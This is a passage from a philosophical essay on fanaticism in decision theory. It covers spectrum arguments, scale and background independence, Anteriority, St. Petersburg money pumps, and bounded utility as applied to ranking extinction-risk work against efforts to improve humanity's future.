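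Beckstead and Thomas start with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each for a ticket with ten times as many years as the last and 99.9% of its probability.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
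| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 11,508 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁸ | 0.001% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looks favorable. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, observes that they could have stopped trading when they had a better than 99% chance of living ten billion years.

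The argument has two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The first premise implies that each ticket is better than the one before it, and transitivity then implies that the final ticket is better than the first. The devil can start from any sure good and continue to any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

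So every theory has to be reckless, timid or intransitive. Recklessness is Beckstead and Thomas's name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A timid theory holds that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight loss of probability, however strictly "slight" is defined. On an intransitive theory, every trade can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas leave it to others to explore that option, and Barrett thinks its drawbacks are too serious to rely on it.

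That leaves timidity as the main way to avoid fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas try to show that it is less plausible than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. This seems an excellent modification. So does the next, which raises the number saved to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After a thousand such changes, a success saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people and a failure saves nobody, but the chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%. A theory that is timid at these odds must reject one of the modifications, even though each saves ten times as many people in a success and only one fewer in a failure, which has a probability of 0.1%.

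Barrett accepts a limited timidity and compares the devil's argument to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Similarly, no slight reduction seems to make a probability that matters negligible, yet 10⁻¹⁸ might be negligible and 50% clearly isn't. If the boundary is vague, each trade will look acceptable on its own even though the whole chain isn't. Barrett thinks a larger payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability as long as both the original and the reduced probability matter.

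This explains why the trades are so tempting, and it fits the common judgment about both ends of the chain. It doesn't determine whether a 0.001% chance, or one in 100,000, is negligible. Among the historical thresholds Barrett lists, the gamble's chance is negligible under the naturalist Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 but not under the mathematician Condorcet's of one in 144,768.

The chain is also much longer than any humanity could follow. If the best feasible future is 10²² times as good as the modest one, someone who insists on a tenfold gain for each 0.1% cut in probability can make only 22 trades, which leaves a 97.8% chance of success. Reaching a 0.001% chance within the same limit takes 11,508 trades, each of which improves the prize by about 0.44%. Those trades still raise expected value, since 0.44% is more than 0.1%. But the intuition behind the argument is about vast improvements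 for a tiny extra risk, so it supports these trades much less. The spectrum argument is therefore better evidence for fanaticism in principle than for taking the 0.001% gamble.

### Consistency across scales

Wilkinson thinks the spectrum argument can be resisted, and offers others that should be harder to resist. One relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, someone who prefers saving one life for certain to a 90% chance of saving two should also prefer saving a thousand for certain to a 90% chance of saving two thousand. The thousandth life is worth as much as the first, at least on the total view that Wilkinson assumes, whereas a rich person gets less out of another dollar.

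Suppose that fanaticism is false, and that no prize at odds of 0.001% is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. One possibility is that some prize at those odds is still better than a smaller sure good. For example, a 0.001% chance of saving a billion people might be better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying both numbers of people by 1,000 gives a choice between a 0.001% chance of saving a trillion people and saving 1,000 for certain. By assumption, the gamble is not better this time, so the ranking has changed with the scale.

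The other possibility is that no prize at 0.001% beats even the smallest sure good. Then somewhere between 0.001% and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise a series of trades, each accepting a slightly lower probability for a larger benefit, would lead back to fanaticism. Wilkinson finds this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability absurd, and adds that nobody knows the relevant probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule.

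Barrett's vague boundary partly answers the second possibility by removing the need for an exact cut-off. People who put a ceiling on utility choose the first possibility and give up Scale Independence. They can argue that the equal value of every life doesn't determine how much risk to take to save more lives. But ordinary caution doesn't explain why scaling up the payoffs would change the ranking. Someone who maximises the expected square root of lives saved is cautious but still satisfies Scale Independence, because multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 multiplies every expected utility by the same factor. A ceiling requires caution that becomes more severe as the stakes rise, and its defenders have to justify that increase.

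### What happened in ancient Egypt

A familiar objection to average utilitarianism is that it makes ancient history relevant to whether to have a child. A moderately happy child raises the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives if the ancient Egyptians were miserable, and may lower it if they flourished. Wilkinson argues that theories of risk can have the same fault.

The square-root rule, which sets utility equal to the square root of total value, can rank two options differently depending on value that neither option affects. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of gaining 3 or nothing. If nothing else exists, the sure gain has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.87. If past events contribute 100 whatever anyone does now, the figures are about 10.05 and 10.07, so the gamble ranks higher. This violates Background Independence,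 the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome should never change a ranking. But the square-root rule is itself fanatical, so this problem alone is no reason to accept fanaticism.

Wilkinson's main argument is aimed at people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Barrett presents a simple version with five equally likely states of the world. A safe option creates one happy life in every state, while a risky one creates 1,000 in the first state and none in the others. The number of happy lives in a distant place also depends on the state, but not on the choice.

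| Happy lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus distant place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Risky option plus distant place | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Under both options, totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives each have a 20% chance. In the remaining 20% of cases, the total is 5 with the safe option and 1,000 with the risky one, so the risky option dominates. The same method works for any probability of winning the prize. If the probability is 0.001%, the example uses 100,000 equally likely states, each with a different number of distant lives from 0 to 99,999. The risky option then dominates if its prize is more than 100,000 lives.

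Someone who rejects fanaticism must say that, when nothing else is at stake, there are some odds at which the risky option is no better than the safe one, however large the prize. Uncertainty about distant lives that the choice doesn't affect can reverse that judgment. In Barrett's table, the distant place is empty exactly when the gamble pays off. Wilkinson reaches the same result with distant events unconnected to the gamble, provided the uncertainty about their value is wide enough in both directions.

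A related problem involves the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. Suppose that uncertainty about its history makes the risky option better. A scholar could spend years finding out exactly how good or bad life there was, and whatever she found, Background Independence would then imply that the risky option was no better. She can predict this before she starts, but until she does the research she must still rank the risky option first. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

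Russell replies that fanatics can't consistently use the general principles behind these arguments. One is Separability, which says that things a choice doesn't affect, whether certain or uncertain, should never change how the options rank. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance. Russell's proof uses lotteries with unlimited prizes that roughly double at each step. Lottery W dominates both X and Y, so Separability implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But Russell arranges the coin flips so that X and Y together always produce the same number of lives as the two plays of W, which means neither option can be better.

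The Indus Valley argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that if, whatever one learned, one option would not be better than another, then it is not better now. Together with stochastic dominance, this implies that fanaticism is false, because a fanatic must value some lotteries, such as St. Petersburg prospects, above every prize those lotteries could yield.

Narrower versions of Separability avoid the contradiction and still lead to fanaticism. One applies only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. Another, which Kosonen describes, applies only where distant events are statistically independent of the options. Russell doubts we have good reason to accept the finite version but not the general one, because the idea that distant events are irrelevant supports both equally. Barrett adds that these conditions would seldom be met in practice, since nobody can be certain that a remote region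 has only finitely many possible histories or is unconnected with local events.

Barrett prefers to judge options by the difference they make, and to ignore tiny chances of an enormous difference. What happened in Egypt then never affects the choice. But this rule can violate stochastic dominance. In the version with 100,000 states, it can favour the safe option even though the risky one gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total.

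Russell also shows how hard it is to keep Background Independence while avoiding both forms of fanaticism. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies all utilities by the same factor, so no ranking changes, and the upper bound rules out positive fanaticism. But if n can be negative, to represent lives of suffering, utility falls without limit (to −1,024 at n = −10 and about −1.1 trillion at n = −40), which results in negative fanaticism.

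Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance still let remote facts matter when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but opponents who accept it have to let them matter in finite cases too. This is an advantage for fanaticism, though a smaller one than it first appears from Wilkinson's argument.

### The same chances for everyone

Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism the most compelling, although he ultimately rejects it. Its central premise, Anteriority, is that if two prospects give each possible individual the same chances of the same kinds of life, including the same chance of never existing, then neither prospect is better. The rationale is that morality is about individuals. If no individual has a reason to prefer one prospect, it is hard to see for whose sake anyone else should prefer it.

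The argument also needs transitivity and two other premises. One is that adding enough people with good lives to a worse outcome can always make it better than a given good outcome. The other is that one prospect is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second.

The proof can be illustrated by comparing the modest good future, which has a hundred billion people, with a world in which humanity soon dies out. Suppose adding 200 billion happy people to the second world would make it better than the modest future. Suppose also that there are 100,000 equally likely states and 100,000 separate groups of 200 billion such possible people. In the first prospect, a different group is added to the second world in each state. Every outcome is then better than the modest future, so this prospect is better than having the modest future for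 certain.

In the second prospect, all 100,000 groups exist together in one state, and in the other 99,999 states humanity soon dies out with nobody added. Each possible person still has a one in 100,000 chance of existing, with the same quality of life as before. By Anteriority, the two prospects are equally good, so the second is also better than the guaranteed modest future. The second prospect is a 0.001% chance of 2 × 10¹⁶ happy people, with early extinction otherwise. The same construction works for any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

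The proof doesn't assume expected value theory, or that twice as many people are twice as good. The premise about adding people also assumes fairly little, though it fails on views on which populations of different sizes can't be compared, or on which no amount of good can compensate for some suffering. Most opponents of fanaticism will have to deny Anteriority.

Tarsney gives several reasons to reject Anteriority. If a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes, Anteriority leads to contradiction, because two prospects can give every individual the same chances even though every outcome of the first is better than every outcome of the second. A fanatic could restrict Anteriority to finite cases, where the proof still works. But Tarsney also doubts that there are facts about which person in one possible world is the same as a given person in another. Anteriority depends on such facts, because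 without them it makes no sense to ask whether each individual's chances are the same.

Tarsney also describes a case in which Anteriority seems to give the wrong answer. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has time to build only one design of spacecraft to carry a few survivors to another star. Design 1 works if one theory of physics is true, Design 2 works if a rival theory is, and the theories are equally likely. The first theory also implies a universe so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while the second implies that humanity is probably alone. The choice of design doesn't change any individual's chances, so Anteriority implies that the two are equally good. But Design 2 saves humanity if the second theory is true, when there are probably no other civilisations, so choosing it makes it almost certain that civilisation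 will survive somewhere. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even if it requires a small extra tax on everyone.

A defender of Anteriority can point out that no individual would have better prospects if humanity chose Design 2, and that the tax would leave everyone alive slightly worse off. Someone who prefers Design 2 anyway cares whether the universe contains a flourishing civilisation, over and above what each person stands to gain. That person has a reason to reject the 0.001% gamble, because the first prospect in the proof guarantees a large and happy civilisation, while the second puts all the happy people in one of the 100,000 states and leads to extinction in the rest.

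## Arguments against fanaticism, and the limits of avoiding it

Few people would stake humanity's future on a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) describes a similar choice for one person, between a hundred years of happy life and a gamble with the same tiny chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. Tarsney expects most people to keep the hundred years, whatever the better life contains. He quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1977 that a theory requiring such a gamble was about as hard to accept as infinite utility.

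Intuitions about numbers like these are weak evidence. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is like the chance of picking one particular atom at random from a hundred billion billion universes. This feels the same as no chance, and everyone would be right to refuse the gamble if the chance were zero. The prize is no easier to grasp, because someone who maximises expected value would need it to be at least 10¹⁰⁰ times as good as the sure thing, and nobody who rejects the gamble has first pictured a prize that good.

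The intuition is harder to dismiss at more familiar odds. A chance of 0.001% is a little lower than that of being dealt a straight flush in five cards, and someone who can imagine those odds may still refuse to stake humanity on them. Tarsney thinks such reactions put the burden of proof on fanatics, who can't meet it just by declaring that maximising expected value is obviously right. But he puts more weight on an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about small probabilities.

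### A game better than all its prizes

In the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each flip. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, there is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on, so each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payoff. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, and anyone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price for a ticket, even though half of all tickets pay $2 and only one in 1,024 pays more than $1,024.

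Bernoulli answered the St. Petersburg paradox by arguing that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. This works for money, but on the total view the prizes could be happy lives, each worth as much as the last. Risk aversion doesn't solve the problem either, unless utility has an upper limit, because the prizes can grow fast enough to offset it.

Fanaticism alone is enough to construct such a game. Suppose the first prize is saving two lives. If fanaticism is true, some second prize is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. Some third prize is so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. For someone who maximises expected value, the first four prizes could be 2, 10, 100 and 2,000 lives saved. The game gives a 1/8 chance of the third prize, and no outcome is worse than nothing, so it must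 be better than getting the second prize for certain. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so a fanatic has to prefer the game to any prize it could give.

Tarsney uses this to build a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than she could have been, whatever happens. In the simplest case, she maximises expected lives saved and can choose between game A and game B, which depend on the same coin. Game C depends on a separate coin.

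| First tails | Chance | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Lives saved in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Flip 4 | 1/16 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

Game A always saves twice as many lives as B. But if she chooses A, she will see the result and can then swap it for C, whose coin is still unflipped. Suppose A saves 32 lives. C has only a 1/16 chance of doing as well, but its expected value is infinite, so she swaps, as she would after any other result. If she foresees this, she knows that choosing A means ending up with C. For any number of lives, B gives a better chance than C of saving at least that many, so she chooses B. She saves half as many lives as she would have by choosing A and keeping the result.

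Learning how the first coin landed harms her. If she had to decide about the swap before it landed, she would keep A, which gives better chances than C. So she gives up half the lives to avoid learning the result.

A fanatic could try to resolve in advance to keep A's result. Tarsney doubts that a past decision has the authority to override preferences that are rational now. He thinks fanatics do better to accept the loss, because if sound principles lead to fanaticism, being unable to bind one's later self is unfortunate but not irrational. This inability is still a real drawback, since a theory of rational choice ought to help people get what they want. But the pump needs a game with no largest prize, which nobody could run, and it can't work in the example with three futures, where no outcome is worth more than 1. The pump is therefore a much stronger objection to fanaticism as a principle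 for every conceivable choice than to maximising expected value when the possible outcomes are limited.

### A lottery better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano derives a contradiction from preferences that look much less extreme. Suppose there are prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 lives and so on without end, and someone would always trade a prize for a 1/2 chance of the next one and a 1/2 chance of nothing. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 0 lives, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9 and so on.

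If we replace every prize with the coin flip she prefers to it, zero lives becomes an even chance of one, one becomes an even chance of three, and three becomes an even chance of nine. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the chance of winning three lives is now 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8, as before. The same is true of every other prize, so the two lotteries are identical, and her preferences imply that the lottery is better than itself.

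If outcomes can also be bad without limit, whether a lottery looks better or worse than nothing can depend on how its terms are grouped. For example, a lottery might have prizes of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by their chances, the first four prizes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and about −1.69. If we add the contributions in pairs from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. If we leave the first one alone and pair the rest, every group is positive, so the lottery looks better than nothing.

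Christiano notes that the first argument is close to one Beckstead and Thomas give against fanaticism. The easiest response is to deny that outcomes can keep improving like this, but that may not be possible for someone who cares about every further life as much as the last. Another response is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but then doubling the chance of every good world might not be an improvement. For people committed to unbounded utility, Christiano suggests a more drastic change, to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to giving up the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole.

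Several readers blamed the assumption that lotteries can have infinitely many prizes, without which neither contradiction arises. Another suggestion was that enormous outcomes might become improbable faster than they become valuable. Christiano answered that his own uncertainty about the number of happy people in the universe already behaves like a St. Petersburg game. If he is right, such lotteries are not purely hypothetical.

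### The same chances, opposite results

Infinite lotteries also produce the contradiction, mentioned earlier, in the argument from Anteriority to fanaticism. Tarsney's proof is easiest to follow on the total view, with a happy life worth +1 and a miserable one worth −1. Each new group of people is twice as large as the last, and a coin determines who exists and how they fare.

| First tails | Chance | Group 1 (1 person) | Group 2 (2 people) | Group 3 (4 people) | Total value |
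|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | Happy | Absent | Absent | +1 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | Miserable | Happy | Absent | +1 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | Miserable | Miserable | Happy | +1 |

If this prospect continues in the same way, its total value is +1 whatever happens. A second prospect swaps happiness and misery throughout, so its total is always −1. Each person has the same chances in both prospects. The person in group 1 has an even chance of happiness or misery, and each person in group 2 has a 1/2 chance of never existing and a 1/4 chance each of happiness and misery. Anteriority therefore implies that the two prospects are equally good, although the first is certain to turn out better.

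Restricting Anteriority to finite cases avoids the contradiction, but Russell's doubt about restricting Separability applies here too. The idea that only each individual's prospects matter supports the principle equally in finite and infinite cases.

### If the future has no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that these problems may affect every real decision. He begins with the Pasadena game, which resembles the St. Petersburg game except that its prizes alternate between good and bad: +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, the prizes become 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, these terms approach about 0.69, but reordering them can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any prospect that includes even a slight chance of playing it.

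Wilkinson's main argument is that our actual future may resemble a game with no definite average value, so we can't dismiss such games as purely hypothetical. The argument concerns a time so distant that we have almost no evidence about what happens after it. If civilisation lasts that long, it may have spread into many clusters, which the expansion of the universe carries so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Suppose each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and that life in them may be good or bad on average. The total value of the future then behaves like what Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, in which the chance of exceeding a given value falls only tenfold when the value rises a hundredfold. Good outcomes add an infinite amount to the average and bad outcomes subtract an infinite amount, so the average is undefined, even if good futures are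 much more likely than bad ones.

Giving Wilkinson's model any probability above zero leaves the whole future without an expected value. Expected value theory then can't rank project S above project V, or either above doing nothing. It doesn't even imply that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices when there is no reason to think they would affect the future differently. The break-even formula avoids the problem only because the example gives the best future a value of 1 and leaves out the most extreme outcomes, which dominate the calculation in Wilkinson's model.

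His proposed fix compares two options percentile by percentile, median with median and so on. It leaves out an equal share of outcomes at the top and bottom and adds up the differences between the rest. The first option is better if this total approaches a positive number or grows without limit as the omitted share shrinks toward zero. The two cereals now tie, and saving one life while leaving everything else unchanged counts as a gain of one life. An earlier theory, which compares percentiles without leaving any out, can rank improving future lives against doing nothing, but it can't evaluate a change in the chance of survival.

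The repaired theory can compare survival work with value-shaping work, although the result differs from the one in the main example. Let p be the chance of surviving to that distant time and g the chance, given survival, that the future is good overall. With the Aquila game's distribution, the theory ranks options by p²(2g − 1), with higher values better. p is squared because raising it makes enormous outcomes more likely and also moves the cut-off further out. Project S raises p by d. Suppose project V moves a probability of kd from bad futures to good ones, instead of from modest futures to the best. If d is small, V ranks above S when k is greater than 2g − 1, which is 0.8 if 90% of surviving futures are good and 0.2 if only 60% are.

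As long as good futures are more likely than bad ones, both projects also rank above saving any finite number of people today, however slightly they change the probabilities. Wilkinson suspects that any faithful extension of expected value theory will have this result. The repair therefore makes fanaticism more extreme, which opponents may see as a reason to reject the whole approach. The repair also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is better. Trimming both ends equally may seem arbitrary, though Wilkinson argues that only this method always values a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint. He concedes that even the repaired theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

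Another response is to be cautious about risk among very good outcomes and correspondingly tolerant of it among very bad ones. In the Aquila game, average utility is still undefined if utility grows with the square root of value, but it is defined if utility grows with the fourth root. The fourth root has no upper limit, so someone with this utility function is still a fanatic and still exposed to the money pump.

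### Why full anti-fanaticism goes in circles

Refusing the one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble doesn't limit how much weight we give to real projects, because they make small changes to substantial probabilities. Someone who objects to sacrificing certain benefits for tiny reductions in extinction risk therefore needs a principle about small changes in probability.

Tarsney calls the principle General Anti-Fanaticism. According to its positive form, there is some improvement, such as saving one more life, and some probability above zero, such that making the improvement in every possible outcome is better than shifting that much probability or less from any outcome to a better one, however much better. A matching negative form concerns losses.

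The principle produces circular preferences. To keep the example short, suppose the threshold is one in three, which is far too high for anyone to accept. Suppose also that there are three equally likely states, and that saving one more life for certain is worth more than any shift of a third of the probability.

| Lives saved | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
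| Prospect 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Prospect 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Prospect 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Moving down one row saves an extra life in two of the states and makes the third much worse. Under the principle, each move is an improvement, because an extra life for certain outweighs keeping a third of the probability on the better outcome. Three moves lead from saving four lives for certain (prospect 0) to saving three for certain (prospect 3). Prospect 0 is plainly better than prospect 3, so the preferences form a circle. With a threshold of one in a million, the same construction takes a million steps to go from saving 1,000,001 lives for certain to saving 1,000,000.

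Tarsney notes that this argument resembles one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose it is always better to give one person an extra year of life than to give each of a million people an extra minute. Over a million such choices, with a different person receiving the year each time, each person gains one year. Choosing the minutes every time would have given each person a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. Some people answer this kind of argument by denying that many trivial benefits add up to a great one. Anti-fanatics cannot give that answer, because enough small shifts in probability always add up to certainty.

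An anti-fanatic could accept the circle. If she ignores only differences smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, the circle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so she would be hard to exploit. Or, when making decisions, she could treat all outcomes above some level as equally good, such as all futures with at least a trillion long and happy lives. Saving another life in such a future would then count for nothing. Tarsney finds both options implausible. Bounded utility that approaches its ceiling without reaching it avoids the circle, and so does ignoring the extreme tails of a prospect. But because they avoid the circle, neither can satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism if every outcome could be at least slightly better.

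### Constrained permissivism

Tarsney concludes that reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. On his view, constrained permissivism, a person may maximise the average of any bounded utility function that always rises with value. She may also have incomplete preferences, so for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. But she is not permitted to be a fanatic about every possible prize, or to accept General Anti-Fanaticism.

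The constraints concern what a person intends to do in later choices. Someone offered games A and B may choose A, but she must not plan to swap it for C whatever the result. She must be open to keeping what she has after at least one possible result, though she need not decide which. Apart from this constraint, she can maximise expected value for as long as she likes. Tarsney allows a utility function that is exactly proportional to value until the stakes become unimaginably large, so someone who follows it will act like a fanatic in almost any choice she could face. He allows less freedom to be anti-fanatical, because General Anti-Fanaticism can go wrong with a finite list of ordinary prospects.

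Incomplete preferences have their own money pump. Suppose someone has no preference between a concert and a play. She trades a concert ticket for a play ticket, then trades that for a worse seat at the same concert. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she ends up worse off. Tarsney answers that she must never intend a series of choices that leads to a clearly worse result than another she could have had. Once she has given up the good concert seat, she must intend to keep the play ticket. She can still change her mind, but so can someone with complete preferences.

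Under constrained permissivism, fanatics have to give up Anteriority and similar principles, while opponents have to accept that taking the one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble need not be irrational. The view gives little guidance. In the example with three futures, a person may set the utility of the modest future, u, almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If k is one half, project V ranks first when u is below about 0.33 and project S when u is above that, so the view allows either ranking. Tarsney expects people to have less freedom in practice, because uncertainty about the rest of the universe often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

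## Bounded utility

A person who maximises expected utility can refuse every fanatical gamble only if her utility has a ceiling. A simple function with this property is

u(x) = x / (x + c),

where x is the value of an outcome, counted upwards from zero, and c is a positive number that she chooses. An outcome worth c has a utility of one half, so c is the halfway point to the ceiling. Outcomes worth 4c, 99c and 999c have utilities of 0.8, 0.99 and 0.999, and no outcome reaches 1.

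Suppose she can have an outcome worth 4c for certain, or a 0.001% chance of some prize and nothing otherwise. No prize has a utility above 1, so the gamble has an expected utility below 0.00001, while the sure thing has 0.8. She would give up the sure thing only for a better than 80% chance of a prize, however large the prize. At small stakes she behaves much like someone who maximises expected value, because doubling an outcome from 0.001c to 0.002c almost doubles its utility. Doubling an outcome from 10c to 20c raises its utility only from 0.91 to 0.95.

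Beckstead and Thomas describe a devil who offers a series of tickets, each with ten times as many happy years as the last and 99.9% of its probability. She stops trading at a definite point. If c is 100 years, she accepts five trades and holds a ticket with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth trade however many years the new ticket offers, because her 100,000 years already have just over 99.9% of the utility that any number of years could have, so no prize can make up for losing 0.1% of the probability.

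### A ceiling on value or on utility

She might adopt this function because she thinks that goodness itself has a limit. The philosopher Bernard Williams took roughly this view of the years in a single life. It is harder to believe about the number of people who live, if every life is worth as much as the last. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

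Or she might think that value has no limit but be cautious in pursuing it. Her choices would be the same, but she would have to explain why such strong caution is reasonable instead of why later lives add almost nothing.

That defence depends on expected utility theory, which represents caution by the shape of the utility function. In a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives less weight to the probabilities of the better outcomes. Such a person might treat a chance p as if it were p², so that 0.001% counts as one in ten billion. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough prize still makes up for the reduced weight. On Buchak's theory, then, caution alone does not rule out fanaticism, and a ceiling on utility needs some other justification.

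One could also leave value unbounded and add a separate rule against fanatical gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, but it seems wrong to them even to rate a slight chance of a grand future far above a guaranteed good one, whatever one then chooses.

### The example with a ceiling

To illustrate the contrast, Moorhouse and MacAskill give their common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, so let u be 0.8 for the modest good future. The break-even leverage is then

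k* = (79 × 0.8 + 1) / (80 × 0.2) = 64.2 / 16 ≈ 4.01,

compared with 0.0126 on the linear view. Project S now ranks first unless project V moves probability more than four times as easily. Rescuing a world that becomes modest adds 0.8, while turning a modest world into the best one adds only 0.2. If k is one half and d is 0.1 percentage points, project S adds about 0.0008 to expected utility and project V adds 0.0001. On the linear view, project V was about 40 times better. If k is 1, the ranking flips when u is about 0.5.

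MacAskill's argument from scale also weakens. With survival at 80% and an average surviving future worth about 0.8, removing every threat to survival would add 0.16, and making every surviving future the best possible would add about the same. On his own figures, the second gain was 36 times the first. The dispute over whether good civilisations tend to improve over time also matters less. If half of all surviving worlds became the best future, instead of one in 80, k* would rise only from 4.01 to 4.5.

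But a ceiling on utility doesn't always favour survival. Suppose the best future is 10,000 times as good as the modest one, and the utility of a future with value x is x / (x + c), rescaled so that the best future still has a utility of 1. The ranking then depends on c, the value at which utility reaches half its ceiling.

| Halfway point c, in modest futures | Utility of the modest future, u | Break-even leverage, k* |
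|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 4.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.013 |

Every utility function in the table is bounded, so nobody who uses one is a fanatic. Someone who uses any of the last three still ranks project V first at equal leverage, and k* in the bottom row is almost the same as on the linear view. Survival comes first only if the curve flattens at about the scale of a civilisation in one solar system.

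The usual motive for a ceiling doesn't require utility to bend so early. Someone who refuses to swap a guaranteed modest future for a 0.001% chance of the best one only needs u to be above 0.00001, and u is higher than that even in the bottom row. If she would also refuse a 1% chance but accept a 2% chance, her u lies between 0.01 and 0.02 and her k* is at most about 0.033. To rank project S first at equal leverage, she must refuse even a 50% chance of the best future. Plenty of people might, since the other 50% is extinction. But the case against fanaticism concerns tiny probabilities, so it doesn't support caution at ordinary odds like these.

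### Small cuts in extinction risk

Someone with bounded utility can still care a great deal about small changes in probability. Tarsney observes that a person who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely, and that survival will probably lead to a very good future, may prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to a benefit they are sure of providing. This is because the benefit would probably go to a world that is already excellent, where it would add hardly any utility.

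Suppose there is a 1% risk of extinction and the only alternative is the modest future, whose hundred billion good lives have a utility of 0.8 on the function above. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, saving 1,000 people for certain is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about 2.5 in a billion. Someone who maximised the expected number of good lives would need a cut of 10 in a billion to match saving those people, so the ceiling here makes small cuts in risk count for four times as much relative to saving lives.

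This depends on extinction being unlikely. If the risk is 20%, the required cut is about 12 in a billion, slightly more than on the linear view. It is larger because the 1,000 people may be nearly all the good there is, and each life adds a lot of utility when the total is near zero.

So a low enough upper bound on utility can lead someone who would reject all of the fanatic's gambles to rank survival work above both value-shaping work and ordinary charity.

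### If the ceiling applies to the whole universe

So far the ceiling has applied only to the value of humanity's future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to apply it to the value of the whole universe, which almost reverses the result. According to leading theories of cosmology, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite. There are then very probably vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so within the range humanity can affect, doing twice as much good adds almost twice as much utility, as on the linear view.

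For the function x / (x + c) the effect is easy to calculate. If the rest of the universe contains value b, then adding x to it raises utility by

[c / (b + c)] × [x / (x + b + c)].

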